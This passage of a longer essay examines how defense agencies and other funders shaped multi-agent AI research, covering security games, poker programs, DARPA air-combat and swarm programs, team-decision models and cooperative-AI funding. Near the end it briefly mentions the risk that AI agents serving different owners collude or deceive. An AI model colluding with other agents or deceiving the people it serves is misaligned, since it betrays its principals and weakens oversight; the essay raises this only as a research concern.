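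Pita and colleagues credit the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, and thank NSF, but do not mention the DoD. The Army became a major sponsor of research on security games in the following decade. *Scalable, Stochastic and Spatiotemporal Game Theory for Real-World Human Adversarial Behavior*, from California State University, Northridge, describes the university's part in a MURI project with USC that ran from 2014 to 2017 and dealt with "criminal and insurgent behavior". Tambe then led a second MURI project, which the Army funded with $6.2 million from 2017 to 2022. According to the research page of Phebe Vayanos, who took over the project in 2019, its subjects included ways to mislead hackers by disguising parts of a computer network.

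### From airports to wildlife parks

The second MURI project also covered joint patrols by rangers and drones in national parks. Tambe's group had already adapted security games to poaching, where the defender has far more data because poachers strike often and leave snares behind. The group's Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) predicts where poachers will be active and then plans patrol routes that rangers can walk. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) lists field tests in Uganda, Cambodia, Malaysia and China.

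*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes one of these tests, in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda. The researchers divided areas of the park into low, medium and high risk, and rangers searched them for five months without being told the ratings. The rangers found signs of poaching in 38 places, and the differences between the risk groups were larger than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.01). The rangers also spent more effort in the high-risk areas, which may account for part of the result. The test evaluated the predictions and did not show that game theory improved the patrols. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that the group was adding PAWS to SMART, software used in more than 800 protected areas.

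The U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* (2019) lists anti-poaching patrols among the results of the Army's basic research, along with Coast Guard schedules and HIV prevention in Los Angeles. Adversarial models funded by an army can therefore help protect elephants. However, these models still represent the poacher as an opponent and leave out whether a payment or a job would stop the poaching at lower cost.

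### Learning from regret

Unlike an airport guard, who knows the layout of the terminals, a poker player has to act without knowing the other players' cards, and each bet may reveal something about the player's own. Since 2007, the main method for such games has been counterfactual regret minimization. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues developed it at the University of Alberta in Canada and described it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2008).

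In the two-target game, for example, two copies of a program play the guard and the attacker. After each round, each copy calculates how much better or worse it would have done with each choice and adds the difference to a running total, called the regret for that choice. In the next round, it picks among the choices with probabilities proportional to their regrets, ignoring any with negative regret.

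| Round | Guard covers first target | Attacker picks first target | Guard's regret afterwards (first, second) | Attacker's regret afterwards (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.75, −0.75 | 0.75, −0.75 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.75, −4.75 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 0.75, −7.5 | 0.5, 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | … | … |

In round 1, the attacker gains 1.25 on average. It would have gained 2 by always picking the first target, so its regret for that target is 0.75. By round 4, the attacker has learned that the guard is at the first target, so it mostly picks the second. The guard eventually reacts, and the two keep adjusting to each other, but their average choices over many rounds settle at the equilibrium, in which the guard covers the first target 80 percent of the time and the attacker picks it 20 percent of the time.

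The proof depends on the game being zero-sum. Let *L* be the average loss, and suppose neither side's average regret exceeds a small number ε. The attacker could then have gained at most *L* + ε against the guard's average play, and the guard could not have reduced its loss below *L* − ε against the attacker's average play. Since the guard could always have held its loss to 0.8, *L* is at most 0.8 + ε. The best attack on the guard's average play therefore gains at most 0.8 + 2ε, and this bound approaches 0.8 as the regrets shrink toward zero.

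Poker has a huge number of decision points, and a player's choice at one affects which others it reaches. Zinkevich and colleagues' idea was to keep a separate total at each of them. If *I* is everything the player knows at some point in the game, the regret for action *a* after *T* rounds is

*R*(*I*, *a*) = Σ [*v*ₜ(*I*, *a*) − *v*ₜ(*I*)], summed over rounds *t* = 1 to *T*

Here *v*ₜ(*I*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* at that point, and *v*ₜ(*I*) is the value of the player's current mixture of actions. Both are "counterfactual" because the program weights them by the chance that the cards and the opponent's moves would lead to that point if the player were trying to reach it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping all these local regrets small also keeps the player's overall regret small. With this method, they could solve simplified versions of poker with 10¹² states, about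 100 times as many as before.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to visit even once. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play it. The program first groups similar hands and bets together, then uses regret minimization to solve this smaller game, which gives it a rough plan called a blueprint (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). Later in each hand, it solves the rest of the game again in much finer detail.

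The second step is risky because a plan that looks good for the rest of the hand may give the opponent an advantage overall. To guard against this, Libratus adds an imaginary choice for each hand the opponent might hold. The opponent can either play on or take the expected winnings that hand would have had under the blueprint. If playing on is worth no more than those winnings, the opponent has gained nothing from the new plan. Each night, Libratus also worked out responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most often.

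In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading poker professionals over 20 days. It beat each of the four and won overall by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Brown and Sandholm put the statistical significance of the overall win at 99.98 percent.

Two years later, the pair's Pluribus program played six-player poker. In the main test, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reports that it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. That was roughly $480 per 100 hands at the stakes they used, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*. Regret minimization does not guarantee an equilibrium with more than two players, and Brown and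 Sandholm (2019) judged the program by its winnings instead. They estimated that its blueprint would have cost about $144 in rented computing time. Poker had long been a test of whether AI could beat people at a game with hidden cards, and these results ended that use.

### Who paid for the poker programs

ARO and NSF supported Libratus, according to GeekWire's *Libratus AI program bested professional poker players no limit Texas Holdem*. The U.S. Army reports that it and NSF paid for the mathematical modeling for Pluribus, while Facebook, where Brown then worked, paid for the poker-specific part.

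Quartz's *A poker AI that beats world class players funded by Facebook* reports that ARO had given Sandholm's laboratory more than $100,000 a year for three years, perhaps enough for a doctoral student or two. The grant was for research on using game theory to steer biological evolution, for example to outmaneuver a disease. The program officer, Purush Iyer, also mentioned dogfights and cybersecurity as possible uses. Anyone who saw only "supported by ARO" on a poker paper would be unlikely to guess that the grant was about biology.

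Much more money came after the method had worked. Sandholm founded a company, Strategy Robot, to sell military applications of the laboratory's research, and Quartz, citing Wired, reports that the Army gave it a two-year contract worth $10 million. In a talk about Libratus, Sandholm had listed war gaming and military planning among its potential uses. Facebook announced that nobody would apply the poker-specific code of Pluribus to defense. According to Sandholm, that code could only play poker, so the restriction had little effect. The general methods were already published, and an army or a company could use them.

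This history suggests that the military selected existing research more than it steered the research. Sandholm had been publishing on poker since at least 2005, and the Army's grant was small and for another subject. Even so, the work attracted the Army because it was adversarial, and the later contract gave the laboratory's founder a strong reason to develop military uses.

### DARPA's air combat programs

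In air combat, a military aim more directly determined how researchers framed the problem. A dogfight resembles the pursuit games that Isaacs studied at RAND, except that each aircraft is both pursuer and evader. In August 2020, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs from eight teams fought in a simulator. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their fights. The programs always had their opponent's exact position, which made the simulated fights much easier than real ones.

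DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program then put AI agents in control of the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and showed that they could fly it in a dogfight. Program manager James Valpiani told Aerospace America that these agents still had "perfect" information and did not rely on live sensors. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that by September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range.

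The current program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is about groups of aircraft that fight beyond visual range. DARPA asked for proposals in November 2022. The program started at $70 million, according to Trimble's *DARPA Moves Autonomous Air Combat To Beyond Visual Range*, and DARPA has since invested over $132 million. Part of the work was fitting ordinary F-16s with equipment that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A test pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and resumed control for the landing.

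AIR will train its agents much as the Air Force trains people. They will start with dogfights, then fight single opponents at increasing range, then fight in pairs, and finally four against four. They will have to use the same sensors as human pilots and cope with jamming and deception. Hidden information will therefore matter as it does in poker, but the agents will have seconds to act and no rulebook that lists every possible move. DARPA plans to pass the results to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, through which the Air Force intends to buy more than 150 semi-autonomous aircraft by the end of the decade.

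In a four-against-four air battle, the aircraft on each side cooperate in a zero-sum game against the other side. DARPA's *AIR* calls for "dominant" autonomy, which leaves little room to frame the contest any other way. Real encounters are often less clear-cut, because both sides may prefer to turn back and an unidentified aircraft may be an airliner. Training software only to win mock battles gives it no incentive to learn this. But AIR is meant to produce working combat software, so its choice of game is weak evidence about how defense funding affects theory.

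The main projects differ widely in who paid for them.

| Work | Opponent | Main sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR, 2007 | Attackers at an airport | Homeland Security, NSF |
| Second USC MURI, 2017–2022 | Hackers, poachers | Army |
| Libratus, 2017 | One poker player | Army, NSF |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five poker players | Army, NSF, Facebook |
| AIR, since 2022 | Groups of enemy aircraft | DARPA |

Defense agencies appear in four of the five rows, so a critic could reasonably conclude that their money made zero-sum games the standard way to study multi-agent AI. But the Defense Department also funds research on other games. Washington University in St. Louis describes a $6.25 million MURI award for game theory on networks that covers diplomacy and supply chains as well as terrorism. The popularity of zero-sum games also has two good explanations that do not depend on the military.

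### Why two-player zero-sum games are easier

The simplest explanation is that researchers study what they can solve. In the two-target game, the guard can hold its average loss to 0.8 whatever the attacker does. The attacker can also make sure of gaining 0.8 whatever the guard does, by picking the first target one time in five. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that the two numbers always match. Let *A* be a table of what one side loses to the other for each pair of choices, and let *x* and *y* be the odds with which the two sides choose, so that *x*ᵀ*Ay* is the average loss. Then

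min over *x*, max over *y* of *x*ᵀ*Ay* = max over *y*, min over *x* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*

As in the guard-and-intruder game, a player can therefore find its best strategy by solving a linear program, which takes a reasonable amount of time even for large tables. If there are several equilibria, each player can take its strategy from any of them, because the resulting combination is also an equilibrium.

None of this holds in general. In the game of the two robots with different owners, Robot 1 may go North, following one equilibrium, while Robot 2 goes South, following the other. They miss each other and earn nothing. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed, with a result about the problem class PPAD, that even finding an equilibrium can be hard.

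A typical PPAD problem is like a maze of one-way corridors. Each room has at most one way in and one way out, and the search starts in a room with only a way out. The path can never revisit a room, since that room would need a second way in, so it must finish at a dead end. Finding that dead end is hard because a short description can define a maze with more rooms than there are atoms in the universe, and nobody knows a general shortcut. Daskalakis and colleagues showed how to turn any such maze into a game whose equilibria reveal a dead end, so a fast method for finding equilibria would also solve every maze. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to games with only two players.

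Surveys of the field such as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also explain that most research on competitive learning concerns two agents because that makes analysis and computation easier. Researchers also use zero-sum games when there is no real opponent. For a robot that must cope with wind or faulty sensors, they can model the uncertainty as an opponent, and the equilibrium strategy then gives the robot the best protection against the worst case.

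Security games are a useful check on this explanation. The publicity-seeking attacker makes the game technically mixed-motive, and Pita and colleagues state that the airport game is not zero-sum. It is still manageable with one type of attacker. For each target, the defender can use a linear program to find the best patrol that would lead the attacker there, and then pick the best of these patrols. Researchers who worked on terrorism thus moved away from zero-sum games when they had another model they could solve. They would have had little reason to do so if their sponsors' interest in conflict had kept them using those games.

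### Board games and company laboratories

The other explanation is that games of skill make good public tests. Backgammon, chess, Go and StarCraft II produced some of the field's most famous results. IBM built the leading backgammon and chess programs of the 1990s, and Google's DeepMind built the programs for Go and StarCraft II. These companies wanted to advance their research and attract attention, and did not need a military customer. In 2022, DeepMind also reached expert level at Stratego, a board game about two armies whose pieces are hidden from each other.

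A two-player contest is attractive because it ends with a winner. Brown and Sandholm (2017) chose two-player poker partly because a third player can collude with another or hand someone the victory by playing badly. Bargaining games are harder to score. If two programs agree on a 60-40 split, an observer can't tell which is the better negotiator without knowing what else they could have agreed to. DARPA prefers measurable tests, so it tends to favor contests, such as the DICE playoffs, for some of the same reasons a company laboratory does.

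Work at company laboratories still had some connection to the military. Brown trained in a laboratory with Army support before joining Facebook, and companies hired many other researchers from universities with defense grants. Defense money could therefore have increased the number of people prepared to work on these games. But zero-sum play could have become prominent without it, since companies with ample money of their own repeatedly chose to work on it.

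### Counts of papers by framing

Famous programs may give a false picture of what most researchers do. The best available count comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda that argues for more work on cooperation. It uses keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems by type of game, then checks which types are cited by papers in different fields.

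| Field of the citing papers | Share of multi-agent citations that went to games of pure conflict |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and reinforcement learning | About 10–15% |
| Other multi-agent research | 4% |
| Economics | 2% |

Games of pure conflict were prominent but not dominant, and received only a small share of the citations even in machine learning. Economics has almost no defense money and the lowest share, as one would expect if military funding were responsible. But the share is only 4 percent in other multi-agent research, which grew out of sensor networks and other defense-funded projects. It is highest in machine learning, where companies produced the best-known results with their own money. The keywords are a rough guide, however, and a few very famous papers on Go could account for much of the difference between fields.

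Team games are probably more common than the famous results suggest. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) reviews 75 papers on cooperative learning, 37 of which used a set of tests where a team of StarCraft units fights a group of enemies. Despite the war theme, this is a team game, because the enemy is part of the environment. Sorting papers by their imagery would put these in the wrong category. The review covers only cooperative papers, so it can't show how common they are compared with other types.

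Mixed-motive games appear to get the least attention. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which introduces a new set of tests for them, describes existing tests as mostly fully cooperative or strictly competitive. A preference for problems researchers can solve could explain this, because a team can be treated as a single decision-maker and the minimax theorem applies to two-player contests. Military control of the research agenda could also explain it, because armed forces command their own units and fight opposing ones. Counts of papers can't separate these explanations unless they also record who funded the work, and no published count seems to do so.

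Changes over time provide slightly more evidence. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes a shift in reinforcement learning around 2019 and 2020, away from two-player contests and toward team games such as Hanabi, a card game in which everyone wins or loses together. Successes in chess, Go and poker had left fewer contests worth solving. The DoD's share of federal funding for university research rose over the decade to 2024. If defense money had made zero-sum games popular, that rise should have slowed the shift.

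## Teams with a shared goal, and agents with different owners

An air combat program such as AIR trains agents to beat an opponent, but the aircraft on each side also have to cooperate. Defense agencies fund a lot of research on cooperation, most of it about robots, software and people who serve one commander. They also fund some research on agents with different owners, but that work has other funders too, including a technology company, several philanthropies and a British research agency.

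### A team that shares one reward

The standard model of a team whose members see different things is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2000, define it for *m* agents with these parts:

- **States.** A state *s* describes the whole situation, such as the positions of two robots and a box.
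- **Actions.** At each step, every agent *i* chooses an action *a*ⁱ.
- **Transitions.** *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*¹, …, *a*ᵐ) is the probability that these actions lead from state *s* to state *s*′.
- **Observations.** Each agent then receives its own observation *o*ⁱ, with probabilities that depend on the actions and the new state. It does not see the state itself or the others' observations.
- **Reward.** *R*(*s*, *a*¹, …, *a*ᵐ) is a single number for the whole team.

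A policy δⁱ gives agent *i* an action for every sequence of observations it could have received so far. The problem is to find the policies that earn the most over a fixed number of steps:

max over δ¹, …, δᵐ of E[Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ¹, …, *a*ₜᵐ)]

Each agent has its own actions and observations, but all the agents share one reward, so the model describes a team game. If each agent had a separate reward *R*ⁱ, the model would also cover zero-sum and mixed-motive games, but there would no longer be one total reward to maximize.

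Suppose two robots each get one of two sensor readings before every move, then choose between two actions. Over three moves, a robot can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories of readings. A policy chooses an action for each history, so each robot has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible policies, and the pair has about 268 million combinations. Over ten moves, the number of combinations has 1,232 digits.

Clever algorithms can skip most combinations, but Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents, the problem is among the hardest in a class called NEXP. This means no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For a single agent with incomplete information, known exact methods take only exponential time.

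The proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge square floor with tiles that must match their neighbors. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square without knowing the other agent's square. The agents must name the same tile if the squares are the same, and matching tiles if the squares are adjacent. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both follow the same valid plan for the entire floor. Finding a perfect policy therefore means solving the puzzle, and the floor can be enormous even when its description is very short.

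This result weakens one explanation for why team games are popular, which is that researchers can treat a team as a single decision-maker. They can do so only if the members share all their information. Team games are still convenient because researchers can compare two methods by a single score.

Bernstein and colleagues credit only the National Science Foundation (NSF), and their examples are two robots pushing a box, a shared communication channel and a group of spacecraft. In a follow-up, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011, first published in 2004), Goldman and Zilberstein thank NSF, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) and NASA. The Air Force thus helped expand research that had begun with civilian money. Defense problems may also have influenced the model indirectly, since it came from the University of Massachusetts, where an earlier group had studied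 vehicle tracking.

### OFFSET's swarms

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics program (OFFSET) ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to let a small infantry unit use swarms of 250 or more drones in a city (Steinquest, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, 2021). Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a complete system from commercial drones and small ground robots. Other teams contributed tactics, interfaces or equipment through short projects called sprints. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last of six field tests, which combined the two companies' fleets into a group of more than 300 vehicles. Simulated vehicles also took part in the mission.

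The person in charge of a swarm picked a "play", as a quarterback does, and adjusted it slightly instead of steering each vehicle. Oregon State University, whose researchers worked on one of the two systems, reports that one person could supervise more than 100 vehicles. In the final test, body sensors showed that the commanders' workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they still completed their missions.

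OFFSET shows why spending on cooperation is a poor measure of spending on theory. A Dec-POMDP researcher would try to compute the best joint policy, whereas OFFSET's engineers wrote plays and tested whether they worked. Their approach was sensible because the program needed working swarms within four years. OFFSET produced software, tactics and evidence about human workload, but it probably affected theory only indirectly.

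### ASIST's model of human teammates

Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), which ran from 2019 to 2024, was closer to basic research. DARPA wanted AI agents that could watch a team of people, infer what each person believed and intended (which psychologists call theory of mind), and offer useful advice. Elliott and Sandberg's 2021 slides, *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, carry the budget code for basic research, 6.1, and list possible uses that include search and rescue, hostage rescue, training and the "force application" of combat missions.

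The program was large for research of this type, with 320 people from 31 organizations (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*). Six groups built AI agents, six groups of social scientists contributed theories of teamwork, and another group ran the experiments.

The second of ASIST's four studies tested whether the agents understood a team well enough to advise it. In the video game Minecraft, 64 teams of three people searched a damaged building for victims. A medic could treat an ordinary victim alone for 10 points, but all three players had to gather to wake a critical victim, who was worth 50. Each player's map showed a different part of the building.

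The experimenters also planted a misunderstanding about the numbered blocks that players could leave outside rooms as messages. For two players, block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here", but the third player's instructions reversed these meanings. If a teammate left block 1 outside an empty room, the third player would expect to find a victim inside. An observer who understood this would predict that the third player was likely to enter, while one who considered only that the room was empty would not.

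The six AI agents and a few human observers judged 24 missions that the agents' developers had not seen. They predicted the final score and who would enter which room, and inferred which map each player had and what each player thought the blocks meant. Freeman and colleagues found that the agents generally did better than guessing, but the human observers did better than every agent on all four measures. The average margin over guessing was 0.47 for people and 0.35 for the agents, which lagged most on the two tasks that involved false beliefs. The comparison was not quite fair, because the people watched video and listened to the players while the agents worked from a stream of game data. Each measure also had only two or three human observers.

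### What happened when the agents gave advice

In the third study, the agents sent text messages to teams during their missions. Two papers by the same group compare the content of the messages with the teams' scores in their second mission. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) covers information and encouragement. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) covers messages that described what a player seemed to think or need. The table gives the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1.

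| Messages | Measure | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Useful information, such as a shortcut | Share of all messages | 0.32 |
| Updates on the mission | Share of all messages | 0.25 |
| Encouragement | Share of all messages | −0.24 |
| Statements about players' thoughts or needs | Number of messages | −0.29 |
| Statements about players' thoughts or needs | Share of all messages | −0.08 |

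Encouragement made up 30 percent of all messages. During one 15-minute mission, an agent sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times, which may have been distracting. Correlations like these can't show that the messages lowered the scores, because an agent may send more encouragement to a team that is already struggling. The evidence against statements about players' thoughts is even weaker, since the share of such statements among all messages had almost no relationship with the score.

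In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) returned to this study with a different method. They sorted the conversations of 111 teams into eight patterns, ranked the patterns by the average score of the missions in each, and tracked how teams moved between them after receiving advice. For the best AI agent, moves to a better pattern exceeded moves to a worse one by 12.5 percentage points. The difference was 5.5 points for a human advisor and slightly below zero for each of the other five agents.

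Teams with no advisor were the most likely to use the better patterns. Sixteen of their 28 missions fell into the top three patterns, compared with nine for the teams that had the best AI agent. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues attribute this to chance differences in the quality of the teams. That may be right, but they judged quality from conversations during the missions, which the advice could already have affected. Measuring skill before the missions would test this better.

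The fourth study used a bomb-disposal game and two AI advisors. Some bombs required three different tools, but each player could carry only two kinds, so the players had to help one another. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) covers 1,095 missions by 276 people. Teams that scored well rated their own teamwork higher, but their scores had no clear effect on how they rated the advisor. This may be because the players did not consider the advisor part of the team.

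DARPA had hoped that over 95 percent of users would use and trust the agents by the last phase, and that teams with an agent would adapt to surprises 60 percent faster than human teams. In ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), however, Adam Fouse of Aptima, a company that helped run the experiments, called the agents' ability to provide the right information at the right time "a bit limited". These agents predate current language models, so the results are a poor guide to what AI could do on the same tasks today.

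The program's data may be its most lasting contribution. The organizers released records of 1,160 games, and *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that the software for the third study is open source. Anyone can use the records and software to study questions that DARPA did not.

ASIST's players had different information but shared a goal, so nobody had a reason to mislead a teammate. The ability to infer someone's false belief would also help a negotiator clear up a misunderstanding or a deceiver exploit one. DARPA's slides list "information operations", a military term that includes influencing an adversary, among the possible applications.

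### The Army's robot teams

The Army Research Laboratory supports university research on robot teams through cooperative agreements. In 2021, it began AI and Autonomy for Multi-Agent Systems (ArtIAMAS), a five-year project with the University of Maryland, College Park, and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). UMBC's *AI and Autonomy for Multi-Agent Systems (ArtIAMAS)* gives the total as $68 million, of which $20 million went to UMBC. The research areas are cooperation among autonomous machines, the use of large amounts of data, and teams of people and machines. UMBC's share covers the last two, including sensors and battlefield networks, so the $68 million is not all for multi-agent theory.

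The laboratory also funds Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology (DCIST), a research alliance led by the University of Pennsylvania. DCIST studies groups of robots that divide up work, share what they sense and keep going when some of them fail. A newer program is meant to draw on DCIST's results. In that program's call for proposals, *Tactical Behaviors for Autonomous Maneuver Collaborative Research Program* (2024), the U.S. Army Research Laboratory seeks groups of agents that learn to "achieve a common objective" in places with adversaries.

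In the scenario for that year, a robot team has just detected an unknown group, which may not have noticed the robots or may be preparing to fight. The robots can learn more by looking over a ridge, but this may reveal their numbers. The call allows that the other group's intentions may be unclear, which could make the problem a mixed-motive game, since both patrols might prefer to withdraw. But the robots' task is to gain an "operational advantage" before contact, and the laboratory will measure how long the enemy can see them, how fast they move and how well they cope with losses. A researcher could add a way for the two groups to signal that they do not want to fight, but would get no credit for it on these measures.

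### What a shared reward hides

Two robots from different companies need to use the same road, which is blocked. Each can help clear it or wait for the other to clear it. The payoffs below form a prisoner's dilemma, like the game that Flood and Dresher tested at RAND.

| Each owner's payoff | Robot 2: clear | Robot 2: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: clear** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Robot 1: wait** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

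As in that game, each side does better with one choice whatever the other does. Here that choice is to wait, so both robots wait and each owner gets 1, although each could have had 3.

A researcher who treats the robots as a team gives both of them the sum of the two payoffs.

| Shared reward | Robot 2: clear | Robot 2: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: clear** | 6 | 5 |
| **Robot 1: wait** | 5 | 2 |

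Now each robot should clear the road whatever the other does, because 6 is more than 5 and 5 is more than 2. The dilemma has disappeared only because the robots' instructions changed. The researcher has not solved it, since the owners still want what they wanted before.

If one company owns both robots, the sum is the right reward, and the first table was the wrong model. If two companies own them, training a robot on the sum can hurt its owner. Suppose Robot 1 learned from the shared reward and Robot 2 learned to serve its own owner. Robot 1 clears the road alone every time, so its owner gets 0 and the other owner gets 5. A test with two copies of Robot 1 would not reveal the problem, because the copies would cooperate perfectly.

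Owners may also care about each other to some degree. Suppose each robot's reward is its own owner's payoff plus *w* times the other owner's. When the other robot clears the road, helping is worth 3 + 3*w* and waiting is worth 5, so the robot should help if *w* is at least ⅔. When the other robot waits, clearing the road is worth 5*w* and waiting is worth 1 + *w*, so the robot should clear it if *w* is at least ¼.

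| Weight on the other owner's payoff | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below ¼ | Wait, whatever the other does |
| Between ¼ and ⅔ | Do the opposite of the other robot |
| Above ⅔ | Clear the road, whatever the other does |

In the middle range, the robots have to settle which of them does the work, and each would prefer that the other do it. Using a team model means assuming that *w* is 1. That assumption is reasonable for a platoon's drones but much less so for allied armies, which have a common enemy but separate budgets and casualties.

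### Who pays for research on different owners

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, set out a research agenda for such problems in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which is also the source of the paper counts in the discussion of games against an opponent. They argued that AI systems need to understand other agents, communicate with them, make credible commitments and support institutions such as rules and reputations. Commitments matter much less in a team game, because no member gains by breaking a promise to the others.

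The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports this kind of research, makes fairly small grants. It reports that one of its largest was $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University from 2021 to 2025. Its new grants in 2024 totalled £657,000, according to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*. The foundation also funds some work on teams, including a $150,974 award from that period to Eugene Vinitsky for research on agents that adapt quickly to new teams.

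The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers doctoral students $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, but does not cover tuition or living costs. Fellows still need someone else to pay their salary, and at an American university that may be a professor with a defense grant.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropy), Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened a larger fund, offering up to $10 million in total. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that most current systems are teams of agents acting for a single "principal", which can be a person or an organization. The funders want research on what happens when agents acting for many different principals interact, including the risk that the agents will collude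 or come into conflict.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities: realistic places to test agents, such as simulated markets; the science of how large groups of agents behave; systems for identity, reputation and commitments; and ways to monitor agents already in use. The funders planned to announce awards in autumn 2026 but do not appear to have done so by early December.

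These funders shape research too. Applicants must show that their project fits the agenda and that commercial incentives are unlikely to lead companies to solve the problem. Google has an interest in the results, since it sells AI agents and would benefit if customers trusted them to deal with other companies' agents. The call focuses on safety in digital markets and networks, which leaves less room for subjects such as bargaining between governments.

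ARIA, a public body under the UK's science ministry, has much more money for its related Scaling Trust program, with nearly £50 million for agents that "coordinate securely on our behalf" (ARIA's *Funded projects*). A binding agreement could solve the problem of the blocked road. If each owner had to pay a fine of more than 2 whenever its robot waited, waiting would be worth less than 3 against a robot that helps and less than −1 against one that waits. Both robots would then do better to clear the road. But the owners would need a way to prove what each robot did and to collect the fine without a judge. ARIA's first projects are mostly about such tools, including cryptography, automatic design of rules for interaction, and hidden marks in a robot's movements that identify the software in control. The program is therefore more useful to security researchers than to theorists who study what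 a fair agreement would be.

Schmidt Sciences has a separate pilot program on agents that negotiate for people and have "differing incentives" (Schmidt Sciences, *AI Agents*). Companies also pay for mixed-motive research directly. In 2022, Meta's laboratory announced Cicero, which matched strong human players at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them.

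NSF may well be more important than any of these funders. Official statistics do not break down its grants by type of game, but NSF committed about $724 million to basic research in university computer science in fiscal 2024. If the cut proposed for NSF in the 2027 budget request applied proportionally to that sum, this research would lose almost $400 million a year. Only a small part of the money goes to multi-agent research, but a $10 million fund could not make up for a cut on that scale.

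### How the sums compare

| Program | Funder | Amount | Whom the agents serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtIAMAS | Army | $68 million over five years | One side |
| Scaling Trust | ARIA | Nearly £50 million | Different owners |
| Two MURI awards on the 2024 multi-agent topic | Office of Naval Research (ONR) | Up to $15 million over five years | Agents with partly conflicting goals |
| The 2026 joint fund | Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others | Up to $10 million over one to two years | Different owners |
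| New grants in 2024 | Cooperative AI Foundation | £657,000 | Mostly different owners |

As a critic would expect, the largest program in the table is a defense program about agents on the same side. But the Office of Naval Research's two awards for theory about agents with partly conflicting goals could be worth more in total than the entire 2026 joint fund. The joint fund would still provide more per year, at least $5 million if it spends its full amount, compared with up to $3 million from the Navy awards. The comparison leaves out many smaller grants from both kinds of funder.

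The grants differ in their terms as well as their size. A grant from the joint fund lasts one or two years and can be worth up to $1 million, whereas a MURI team is funded for five years, long enough for a student to complete a doctorate on a difficult theorem. But the joint fund, unlike MURI, is open to universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world. Schmidt Sciences also limits overhead to 10 percent of a project, so more of the money reaches the researchers.

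### Defense money for negotiation and diplomacy

Defense funding for research on partly conflicting interests includes ONR's 2024 topic, the MURI award at Washington University in St. Louis, and DARPA's SHADE project (Stabilizing Hostilities through Arbitration and Diplomatic Engagement). SHADE has funded research on the game of Diplomacy. Part of the game's appeal is that players can win only with help from people they have reason to distrust.

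Armed forces have good reasons to fund mixed-motive research. If two navies' unmanned boats meet at sea, both sides lose if a misunderstanding starts a war, and a commander needs to know whether the other side's machines will back down. Civilian funders might consider these problems too military, so defense money could support some research that would otherwise have no sponsor. The same research can serve one side against the other, since a program that detects lies in a negotiation may also help its owner lie more convincingly.

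### Civilian uses of team research

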